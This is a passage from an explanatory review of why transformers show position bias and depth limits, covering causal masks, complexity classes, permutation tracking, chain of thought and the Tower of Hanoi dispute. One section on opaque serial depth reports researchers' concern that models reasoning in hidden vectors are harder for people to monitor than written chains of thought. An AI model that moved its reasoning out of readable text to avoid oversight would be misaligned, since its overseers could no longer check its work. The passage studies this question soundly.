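|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |

This is primacy without recency, because the end of the text has even less influence than the middle. Real transformers also have residual connections, which preserve each position's old vector. Suppose that each layer in the three-token example mixes equal parts of the old vector and the new average. After two layers, the tokens' shares are 32%, 24% and 44%, which already form a slight U shape. The last token now has the largest share because part of its information reaches the output without being averaged with anything.

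Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove more general versions of both effects. Under mild assumptions, the causal mask moves influence towards the beginning with every layer, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end.

They then tested the theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each input token affected the predicted next token, and compared this with the theory's predictions from each model's mask, position scheme and residual connections. The error is the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that the measured influence would have to move to match the prediction. It was 0.62 for a theory without residual connections and 0.09 for theirs.

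Assuming that every layer keeps exactly half of the old vector barely helped, with an error of 0.60, probably because so little of the last token's influence then goes straight to the output. That direct share is the kept fraction raised to the power of the number of layers. In a network with 24 layers that each keep half, it is less than one part in ten million. If they each keep 90%, it is 8%, far more than the 0.05% that would be an equal share in a text of 2,048 tokens. Training determines how much each layer keeps, so even this architectural theory relies on something the network learned.

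To exclude the effects of training, Chowdhury gave a 24-layer Qwen2 network random weights and measured how much each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final vector. Influence followed a U shape, highest at the beginning and end, and the ranking of positions correlated at 0.99 with the theory. Switching off RoPE, the rotation that encodes position, made almost no difference. Untrained GPT-2 networks also showed the U. So did the trained Qwen2, where the gap between the most and least influential positions was about a thousandfold, compared with about a hundredfold before training.

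The training text can't explain a U-shaped pattern of influence across positions in an untrained network. But Chowdhury warns that influence is not the same as retrieval accuracy, and that training might overcome the bias. An untrained network can't retrieve anything. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave the connection with retrieval to future work.

The theory for untrained networks also doesn't fully explain recency, because it gives extra influence only to the very last token. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the question came after the passages, so the last token was never in the passage that contained the answer. Chowdhury found that the trained network had spread the advantage over the last 10–15% of the text. Training must therefore help to explain why models use the last document well.

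Chowdhury also calls the middle a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks with the factorial of the number of layers. This factorial decline holds only in the formula without residual connections, which gives the midpoint an influence of about 10⁻²⁶ for 24 layers. The gap he measured is far smaller and much easier for training to overcome.

Another feature of trained transformers also favours the beginning. Many of their attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer, put most of their weight on the first token even when it is meaningless, which makes it what researchers call an attention sink. A head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. Wu and colleagues point to earlier experiments that fit this explanation. When a mask let every position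 attend to a group of opening tokens, all of those tokens became sinks, and when the weights no longer had to be positive, sinks were weaker.

### Why the training task might favour them too

Favoring recent information can also be sensible. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler showed that a word is more likely to appear in today's newspaper headlines if it appeared recently, and that this likelihood declines with time in much the same way as human memory does. A person who remembers recent things best therefore remembers what they are most likely to need. Recent text is likewise more useful to a network that predicts text, since a character mentioned in the last paragraph is more likely to matter to the next sentence than one last mentioned fifty pages ago.

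Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether the choice of task alone could produce position bias. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama network from scratch on lists of 64 nouns, using two tasks from memory research. In free recall, the network had to repeat the whole list in any order, so it needed every item equally. In running span, it had to repeat only the last few items, with the number chosen at random from 1 to 7. It needed the last item in every trial and the seventh from the end in one trial out of seven, and it never needed anything earlier.

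Networks trained on running span recalled the most recent items best. Those trained on free recall remembered the whole list almost perfectly, but they usually began with the first item and went through the list in order, as people tend to. GPT-2 networks trained on both tasks together recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Results were similar when the networks had to complete a sequence of symbols, which is closer to predicting text.

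Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the U is an optimal adaptation to these demands "under model architectural constraints". That qualification matters because the combined task still required the network to recall the whole list, and a perfect learner would have recalled all 64 items, as it would on free recall alone. The task explains which items a limited network remembers best, but not why it forgets any. Similarly, text statistics explained the direction of the cipher errors but not the noise.

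However, an ideal reader may have some position bias. In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out how such a reader would decide which document contains the answer. For each document, it would multiply how often the answer was in that position in training by how well its content fits the question, compared with the wrong documents that usually appear in that position.

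An ideal reader would rely on position only when the content leaves real doubt. Suppose the answer was in the last document three times as often as in a certain middle one. If both fit the question equally well, the ideal reader gives the last one a 75% chance of containing the answer. If the middle one fits a thousand times better, that chance falls to 0.3%.

The original experiment left little such doubt. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept only unambiguous questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo could answer most questions when given only the passage containing the answer. A perfect predictor's accuracy curve would have been almost flat, so the depth of the U must come from some limit on how well the network reads.

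### Changing the network and the task separately

To separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on free recall. One was a recurrent network, which reads the list one item at a time. It showed strong primacy, recalling the beginning of the list almost perfectly. The other was T5, which can process each position of the input using information from every other position. T5 recalled all parts of the list about equally well and was equally likely to begin its recall at any position. Both networks were trained on the same task, so the task alone cannot explain this difference.

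It seems, then, that primacy in this task requires a network that reads in one direction. But the recurrent network has no stack of causally masked attention layers, so the multiplying routes that Wu and colleagues describe can't be the only cause of primacy. Reading in both directions also doesn't guarantee a flat curve. Flan-UL2 is a larger model with a design like T5's. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when Liu and colleagues gave it texts no longer than those it was trained on, but followed a U-shaped curve on longer texts.

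In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) came closer to the experiment needed to test a task-level account. They compared a transformer with two state-space models, which carry a running summary forward instead of using attention. All three were about the same size and were trained on the same text. They gave each model 800 questions with ten documents and varied the position of the document that contained the answer.

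| Model | Beginning compared with middle | End compared with middle |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Pythia) | +5.2 points | +7.5 points |
| State-space model (Mamba) | −0.1 points | +7.7 points |
| State-space model (Mamba-2) | −1.8 points | +10.5 points |

If the text and the objective caused these biases, all three models should have favored both the beginning and the end, but they shared only the bias toward the end. When the researchers compared Mamba models trained on two different collections of text, overall accuracy changed, but they detected no change in the shape of the curve. An explanation based only on the text and objective could therefore have predicted the advantage of the end but not that of the beginning.

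This is still weak evidence that the task causes recency. State-space models also have residual connections, and a running summary may lose older information, so the shared recency could come from the models' designs. The researchers describe their results as exploratory, and the models differed in depth and in how they represent position.

The prompt also had a large effect. Repeating the question before the documents gave a primacy advantage of 10.3 points to one state-space model that previously had none. A different template cut the transformer's primacy advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5.

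These results are also hard to reconcile with the strong primacy of Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network, which carries a summary forward too. The tasks may explain the difference. A network that recites an entire list has to start somewhere, and the first item is a natural place, but answering a question about one document doesn't favor the beginning in this way.

Disrupting attention sinks also separates primacy from recency. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention in the layers where the first token was a strong sink. Performance on the running span task was almost unaffected. On free recall, the GPT-2 networks' recall fell most for the first item, and in those trained on both tasks the U-shaped recall curve disappeared completely. So primacy in these networks depends on the layers with sinks, but recency does not.

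The intervention was crude because those layers also have other functions. Recall also fell across the rest of the list, whereas disrupting attention to other positions reduced it only locally. The first token seems to help the network recall the whole list, and favouring the beginning is only part of that role.

Wu and colleagues varied the training data for small attention networks that had to find which of eight labelled items matched a final one. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured the beginning, and networks with more layers favoured it more, but none showed the U-shaped pattern of using both ends better than the middle. The U appeared only when the match was always either first or last in the training examples. Even then, a network with a causal mask but no other information about position learned to favour only the beginning. In these networks, the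 U therefore depended on both the architecture and the training data.

Further training data can also remove much of the U from a finished model. Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on about 2,300 more examples, each with 20 documents in random order, to give the answer it had given when it saw only the right document. The training took 51 minutes on one graphics processor and left the architecture unchanged.

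| Position of the answer among 20 documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 62.8% | 53.3% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 63.5% |
| After | 58.4% | 61.5% | 64.6% | 68.1% | 73.9% |

Training removed the dip in the middle, so the dip was fixable in this model. The same training improved performance in the middle positions in all six models tested, and it also helped with pairs of random codes, which the training examples didn't include.

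The order of the documents in those examples mattered too. In a related experiment, the researchers trained one copy of Vicuna on examples that listed the most misleading documents first, as a search engine would, and another on examples with the documents shuffled. The first copy got 53.3% right when the answer came first, and the second got 62.2%. An ideal reader would behave similarly, because it would learn to distrust convincing documents near the top.

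After training on shuffled documents, Vicuna still performed better when the relevant document was near the end of the prompt. The researchers traced this bias to RoPE, the model's position encoding, which in Vicuna favours nearby tokens. When they reduced the distances that RoPE encodes between documents, performance varied less with position. The same change had deepened the U-shaped performance curve of the original model, so that model's bias towards the beginning had been masking a second bias that came from the architecture.

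High accuracy can also hide a bias. In the experiment that combined free recall and running span, the Llama network recalled nearly the whole list, with almost equal accuracy across positions. But it tended to start its recall from either the beginning or the end of the list, much like the smaller networks that forgot the middle. Similarly, o1's token counts showed a difference between rare and common acronyms that its accuracy hid. A current model that finds every fact in a long text may therefore still favour some positions, and a harder task, like the mathematics problems surrounded by other problems, may be needed to reveal this.

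## Steps that must be done in order: the limit set by network depth

Further training removed the dip in the middle of Vicuna's accuracy curve, but training can't add layers to an existing network. If each step of a problem depends on the result of the previous step, a network that must answer in a single forward pass may have too few layers to complete them all.

A model has the same number of layers however long the text is. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of work whether the text has ten tokens or 100,000, but with the longer text it processes ten thousand times as many vectors in each round.

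### A ball under one of five cups

Suppose there is a ball under the third of five cups, and somebody swaps the contents of two cups four times:

| Cups swapped | Ball is now under |
|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | cup 5 |
| 2 and 5 | cup 2 |
| 1 and 2 | cup 1 |
| 1 and 4 | cup 4 |

Following the ball through a thousand swaps, one at a time, takes a thousand sequential steps. A solver can use fewer sequential steps by combining swaps, which it can do without knowing where the ball is. The next table shows where the contents of each cup end up.

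| Starting cup | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two swaps | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Last two swaps | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| All four swaps | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Two people could fill in the first two rows at the same time, and the last row follows from them. In the first row, the ball moves from cup 3 to cup 2, and in the second it moves from cup 2 to cup 4. Pairing up swaps like this takes three rounds for eight swaps, ten for a thousand and twenty for a million, or about log₂ *n* rounds for *n* swaps. The number of rounds is far smaller than *n*, but it still grows with the list, while the number of layers stays the same.

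Each row of the table is a permutation, a rule for where each item goes. Five items have 120 permutations. In the general version of the problem, each instruction can be any of the 120 instead of just a swap, and the solver has to work out the combined effect of the whole list.

Some versions have a shortcut that needs no pairing. With only two cups, the solver can count the swaps, because an even number leaves the ball where it started. If every instruction moves the contents of all five cups some number of places around a circle, the solver can add up those numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 5. Order doesn't matter in either case, and one layer can add up many numbers at once. Order does matter with three or four cups, but the solver can still break the problem into a fixed number of counting stages. Five is the smallest number of cups for which nobody knows how to do this.

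### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists study this question by comparing networks to circuits, which are made of simple gates that take 0s and 1s as input and output a 0 or a 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of a fixed depth whose gates can each take any number of inputs and output 1 if at least *k* of them are 1. The number of gates can grow only polynomially with the length of the input. Doubling the length might multiply the number of gates by eight, for example, but it can't square that number every time.

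In NC1, each gate reads only two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to log *n*. NC1 contains everything in TC0, because a tree of two-input gates can do the counting that a single TC0 gate does. It also contains the five-cup problem, by the pairing method. In 1989 David Barrington published a proof that any problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a list of permutations of five items, which makes the five-cup problem among the hardest in the class. A fixed-depth shortcut for five cups would therefore work for all of NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Following a single ball is just as hard, because Barrington's lists either leave everything in place or move the contents of all five cups.

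In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that in one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that the network's numbers have roughly log *n* bits of precision for a text of *n* tokens, which is enough to point to any position in the text but not to store a long text in a single vector. Earlier proofs that a transformer could compute anything a computer can had assumed unlimited precision, which no real network has.

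Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism, which also makes transformers practical to train on huge amounts of text. Transformers do nearly all their work in parallel, and a computer with enough processors could solve any problem in TC0 in constant time. They suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

Their theorem rules out the five-cup problem only if TC0 and NC1 are different. Most complexity theorists believe they are, but as of 2026 nobody seems to have proved it. In October OpenAI released AI-written results on 40 groups of problems in theoretical computer science, but none of the titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is about this question. In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow calls the proof the year's most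 important result in the field so far, but says that it doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

Two other results don't depend on that assumption. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network whose precision stays constant as the text gets longer can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits use gates that can't count. Theorists showed in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. These circuits can't solve the cup problem either, because each 1 could stand for a swap of cups 1 and 2.

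Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, studied a different problem, in which the prompt contains several lookup tables and the entry found in one table gives the position to look up in the next. They proved that for any fixed number of tables *L*, a left-to-right transformer with *L* layers needs vectors whose dimension grows as a power of the input length. One extra layer makes the problem exponentially easier. They also found a task that a much smaller and shallower network can solve if it reads in both directions, so part of the difficulty comes from the causal mask.

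### Ways of adding steps

These limits apply to a single forward pass. A model that can read its own output can do much more. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* tokens of working can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can. It can write down the output of one gate at a time, looking up each gate's inputs among the tokens it has already written. In the cup example, a model would write "5, 2, 1, 4", where each number depends only on the one before it and the next swap.

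More layers also help. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer whose number of layers grows in proportion to log *n* can solve the cup problem, track any system with a fixed number of possible states, and decide whether a route connects two points on a map. When they trained networks on state tracking, the number of layers needed closely matched the theory.

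Logarithmic growth is so slow that the limit may hardly matter in practice for problems like this. If a network needed four layers for each round of pairing, 80 layers would be enough for 2²⁰ swaps, or about a million. The limit is more serious for problems that nobody knows how to divide up, such as working out the output of a large circuit in which each gate may depend on the ones before it. Theorists suspect that this problem has no general shortcut. If they are right, a model would need roughly one step for every level of the circuit.

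Meaningless text, such as a row of dots before the answer, helps much less. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that this filler makes a forward pass wider but not deeper. It gives the network extra positions to work on in parallel, but the dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first as a written "5" can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that, with enough filler, a fixed-depth transformer can solve every problem in TC0 but none outside it.

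Researchers have recently tried to put numbers on this. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest sequence of elementary operations that a model can perform between one readable piece of text and the next. Adding up 1,000 numbers counts as ten operations, because a computer can add them in pairs. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each model accepts, are:

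| Model | Opaque serial depth | Increase if the text were twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 20 |

Longer text therefore adds only a few serial steps. Most of the operations in the large totals are small parts of the arithmetic inside each layer, so the totals don't mean that Gemma can take thousands of reasoning steps in one pass.

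Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of each vector, and *S* is the number of tokens in the text. A model with 100 layers, vectors of length 16,384 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 17 + 17), or 9,000. Doubling the length of the text raises this to 9,100, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 18,000.

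Some experimental models feed a vector from the last layer back into the first layer instead of writing a token. If the 100-layer model did this 500 times, its depth would be 4.5 million. Both groups of researchers worry about such designs because vectors are harder for people to read than a written chain of thought. Depth has changed little in ordinary models. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

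The measure is less reliable for comparing unusual designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it has a long series of operations that do very little computing. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

### How trained networks track permutations

The theorems describe what a network could compute with the best possible weights, which training might not find. He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of permutations of five items, using only the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce. Some of the networks had to answer without writing any steps, but in training they received the correct running result at every position in the list. The researchers then measured how far along a list each network could track the running result.

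| Layers | Permutations tracked |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Longer lists didn't help the two- and four-layer networks get any further, as we would expect if depth set the limit. Going from two layers to four roughly quadrupled the distance the networks reached, which is what we would expect if each extra layer allowed one more round of pairing and so doubled the distance. At that rate, going from four layers to eight should have multiplied it by 16, but it only quadrupled again. The larger network may have used its layers less efficiently, but the longest lists had only 128 permutations, so we couldn't have measured a much greater distance.

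When He and colleagues trained networks to write the running result after each permutation in a list, the networks solved lists of every length up to 128. Replacing the written steps with filler lowered accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) compared architectures by training several kinds of network on the same permutation problems. A recurrent network needed only one layer, however long the list was. Transformers needed more layers for longer lists, and so did the state-space model Mamba, whose running summary can be computed in parallel. The failure therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task.

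*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines the internal workings of transformer language models trained or fine-tuned to compose permutations. The models learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring permutations in stages, much like the pairing method. Others first worked out whether the whole list amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used the staged method to choose among the rest. Models that learned the first method usually generalized better to longer lists. Training a model on a different task beforehand could push it towards either method, so the architecture doesn't determine which one a network will use.

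### Failures on short lists

A theorem about growing inputs shows that a network will fail beyond some length, but it doesn't show whether that length is ten or ten million. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer might easily solve small cases of the problems their theorem rules out. Researchers need evidence that the input was long enough for depth to matter before they attribute a particular failure to depth.

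A test of larger models by He and colleagues shows why this matters. They described an object with 60 possible orientations, told Qwen3 models what each rotation did, and asked for the object's final orientation after a list of rotations. With only four rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time when it could write out its steps, but no Qwen3 model scored above 3% without doing so.

Depth is a very unlikely explanation for this. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and a network with two layers managed about eight permutations after training on the task. Without written steps, the Qwen3 models also did equally badly on two easier versions of the problem, both of which have fixed-depth shortcuts. They probably hadn't learned to do this kind of task in one pass. Even with written steps, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 29% with eight rotations.

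The small networks also had failures of this kind. A fixed-depth circuit can always solve one of the easier problems, but the networks without written steps scored only 25% on long lists because they didn't learn the method in training. Networks that wrote a running result only after every second permutation, or less often, did no better than chance. The depth limit can't explain why they failed to combine two permutations at a time, because networks with the same number of layers had tracked about 30 without written steps.

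### Two facts in one pass

Questions that combine two facts need very few steps. To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall that he was married to Yoko Ono. Often, a language model can output each fact separately but can't combine them without writing down the first.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked inside models as they answered such questions. The models identified the person linking the two steps, here Lennon, in early layers and found the final answer in later ones. The researchers suspected that the models sometimes identified Lennon too late, after the layers that stored the fact about his wife. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, which gave the network another chance to use those layers. In some models, this could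 correct more than half of the wrong answers.

The network fails because it stores the second fact in too early a layer, not because it has too few layers overall. A network that stored facts about Lennon in both its early and late layers could answer, and so could one that ran through the same layers twice. Nothing in the architecture stops a network from learning a fact in two places, so the failure can be fixed.

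Newer models are much better at answering two-step and three-step questions without writing any reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The answer is radon, since Tesla died at 86. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with about 10% and 4% for GPT-4. On four-step questions, every model did little or no better than chance.

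Greenblatt estimated in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the math problems that take a person about three and a half minutes. This time horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. Network depth doesn't seem to have grown nearly as fast, at least in models whose designs are public, so most of the improvement probably comes from better use of the layers.

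Greenblatt also found that adding filler text or repeating the question greatly improved the best models' accuracy on questions with several steps. Filler adds hardly any serial steps, so a lack of layers can't have been the only reason these models failed. They apparently needed more room to work in parallel. Repeating the question also helps the network get around the causal mask, as it did when models searched long lists of codes.

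### Facts that seldom appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) explains the benefit of written steps by how facts are distributed in training text. A text about Lake Bled may mention that it is in Slovenia, and a text about Slovenia may mention that people there use the euro, but few texts mention the lake and the currency together. A model that writes "Slovenia" first can get from the lake to the euro in two familiar steps.

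A small calculation shows how much this can help. Take three yes-or-no facts, A, B and C, each of which is true half of the time. B matches A in 90% of cases, and C matches B in 90%. The training text mentions A with B and B with C, but never A with C. A network that tries to predict C directly from A has no examples to learn from, so it might fall back on how common C is and say 50%. If it works out B first, the chance that C matches A is

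0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

which is correct.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that such a gap exists in a simple case, where each variable directly affects only the next one in a chain. They then trained language models on data from more complicated networks, with only some of the variables included in each example. Writing out intermediate variables helped only when the training examples grouped together variables that directly influenced one another.

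This explanation needs an extra assumption about the learner, as the teleological account of cipher errors did. An ideal learner that knew how A relates to B and B to C could work out the 82% without writing anything down, so the text doesn't force a network to fall back on 50%. Locality explains why a network gets no direct practice with the question, but not why it can't combine what it has learned.

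Both explanations predict that models will do worse without written steps, so a drop in accuracy alone can't show which is right. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of thought of four open reasoning models with filler, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. They attribute the remaining accuracy to problems that a model can solve without serial steps. But nobody knows how many steps those problems require, and accuracy could have fallen partly because the models had never practised answering directly.

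A better test is to train a network directly on questions and answers without the intermediate steps. If the problem was that the facts were too far apart in the training text, this should close the gap. If depth is the cause, the network should improve on short problems but still fail on longer ones, and adding layers should increase the length at which it fails. The permutation experiments fit the depth explanation. Every training list included the correct result at every position, so no fact was missing, yet the networks still failed beyond a length that depended on the number of layers.

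Questions that combine two facts look more like the first pattern. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could combine two facts without writing out the steps if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. If they had learned the facts from separate documents, they did no better than chance unless they wrote out the steps. The number of layers and steps was the same in both cases, so the difference came from where the facts appeared.

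Real facts complicate this picture. Few texts can mention Tesla's age at death together with radon, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered most of Greenblatt's two-step questions. One possible reason is that famous facts appear in many contexts in the training text, so a network may learn them in late layers as well as early ones, while invented facts appear only in the fine-tuning documents. If so, locality and depth are both involved, because the training text affects which layers store a fact, and the order of the layers determines whether the network can use it in time.

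## How to tell an architectural limit from a fixable gap

A model that can't combine two facts in one pass may have learned the second fact in too early a layer, or it may just need to write the first one down. Its wrong answers look the same either way, so researchers have to find the cause by changing something and seeing whether the failure goes away.

### Eight things to change

The table lists eight possible changes, roughly from easiest to hardest. Anyone can reword a prompt in a minute, but few groups can afford to retrain a large model from scratch, so researchers usually run the expensive tests on small networks. Intervening on activations, the vectors inside a running network, takes little computation, but it comes last because researchers need the model's weights and a good idea of where to look.

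| Change | If the failure disappears | If it remains | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The network could already do the task | Very little, since another prompt may work | Putting part of the answer in the prompt |
| Room for written working | Answering at once was the obstacle | The model may be getting the steps themselves wrong | Assuming that the network had too few layers |
| Brief further training | The architecture allows the task | The training may have been too short or badly chosen | Testing on problems too similar to the training examples |
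| Training data | The old data caused the failure or allowed it | The data are probably not the only cause | Changing the amount of data as well as its content |
| Training objective | The old objective caused the failure or allowed it | The objective is probably not the only cause | Changing the network's design at the same time |
| Size | The old network was too small or had trained too little | Size alone is not the remedy | Forgetting that larger models usually have more layers and more training text |
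| Architecture, with the same data and objective | The old design contributed | The designs may share a weakness, or the cause may be the training | Concluding that the old design could never have succeeded |
| Internal activations | The altered signal was part of the cause | The signal may be the wrong one, or the network may have a copy elsewhere | Damaging other functions and treating the result as evidence |

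When a model does better by writing out its working, the reason is hard to identify, because writing adds serial steps, room to work in parallel and a way to break up unfamiliar questions. Researchers can compare the written working with filler text. If filler helps as much, a lack of serial steps was probably not the problem.

Comparing models of different sizes requires similar care, because the number of layers is part of the architecture. If a deeper model succeeds where a shallower one fails, the shallower one may still have had an architectural limit. Making the network wider but no deeper is a cleaner test of whether it only lacked capacity.

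Changing the architecture can show that the old design made a task harder, but not that it made the task impossible. In Cosma and colleagues' experiments, small networks learned spelling much sooner when they could look up the letters in each token, but larger networks learned it without the lookup.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

To call a failure an architectural limit is to claim that no prompt, training data or further training would remove it. One success with the same architecture refutes that claim. For example, Qwen2.5-VL confused coloured letters in crowded pictures until Haputhanthri and colleagues gave it further training. Repeated failures can't prove that a limit is architectural, because there is always another prompt or training method to try.

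A success counts against a supposed architectural limit only if the network solved the task itself. A model that picks the right one of two paths half of the time does no better than chance, and one that runs a program has had outside help. If the supposed limit concerns long inputs, success on short ones doesn't count against it either. For example, a two-layer network that tracks eight permutations doesn't contradict a theorem about what happens as lists grow.

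A theorem can establish a limit because it covers every possible setting of the weights. Sometimes simple arithmetic is enough. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model needs ten tokens to write each move and can write at most 64,000 tokens. The shortest solution for 13 disks has 8,191 moves, which would take 81,910 tokens, so no amount of training would let the model write it out in that format.

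Researchers can find evidence for an architectural limit even without a theorem. They can try several kinds of training, and check whether the point of failure moves when they change the suspected cause but not when they change other things. The evidence from He and colleagues' permutation-tracking networks is fairly strong by this standard, though a better training method might have produced better results with the same layers.

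### The dispute over reasoning models

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers must swap sides on a one-row board. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

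Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, leading models in early 2025, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell almost to zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

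*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, raised two main objections. One, which is plainly right, is that Shojaee and colleagues counted failures on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. They have since removed these puzzles, but the models had already collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle takes only 11 moves.

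The other objection was that long answers didn't fit into the models' output allowance. An early version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks because it wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen's corrected figure is 12 or 13 disks. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the allowance can't explain failures at that size.

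Lawsen then argued that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but stopping early would not produce a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 moves for ten disks and around move 40 for eight.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all of the programs were correct, although there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that letting a program do the work reveals nothing about a model's own reasoning, and compare it to a student using software in an integration exam. But the two sides' results are compatible. The models could describe the method, and giving it to them didn't help, so they probably had trouble carrying it out.

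### How small errors add up

If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* moves without an error with probability *p*ⁿ. The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
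| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would fail on most ten-disk puzzles, and one that gets 99% right would almost never solve one, so a collapse to zero can happen without an architectural limit.

A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, however. With a constant rate, the first error would come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. A small error rate can't explain the River Crossing failures either, because a model would have to get about a quarter of its moves wrong to fail 95% of the time on an 11-move puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would mean the failure comes from a gap in the training data.

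Another test checked whether the random choice of tokens caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always wrote the most probable token, and it did so at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out bad luck in sampling but not accumulated error, because if the network gives a wrong move the highest probability, it will make that mistake every time.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain how small errors could produce a more sudden collapse. They propose that attention always puts a little weight on the wrong tokens. In a long, repetitive text these errors push in similar directions, and the network writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go. With two directions, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

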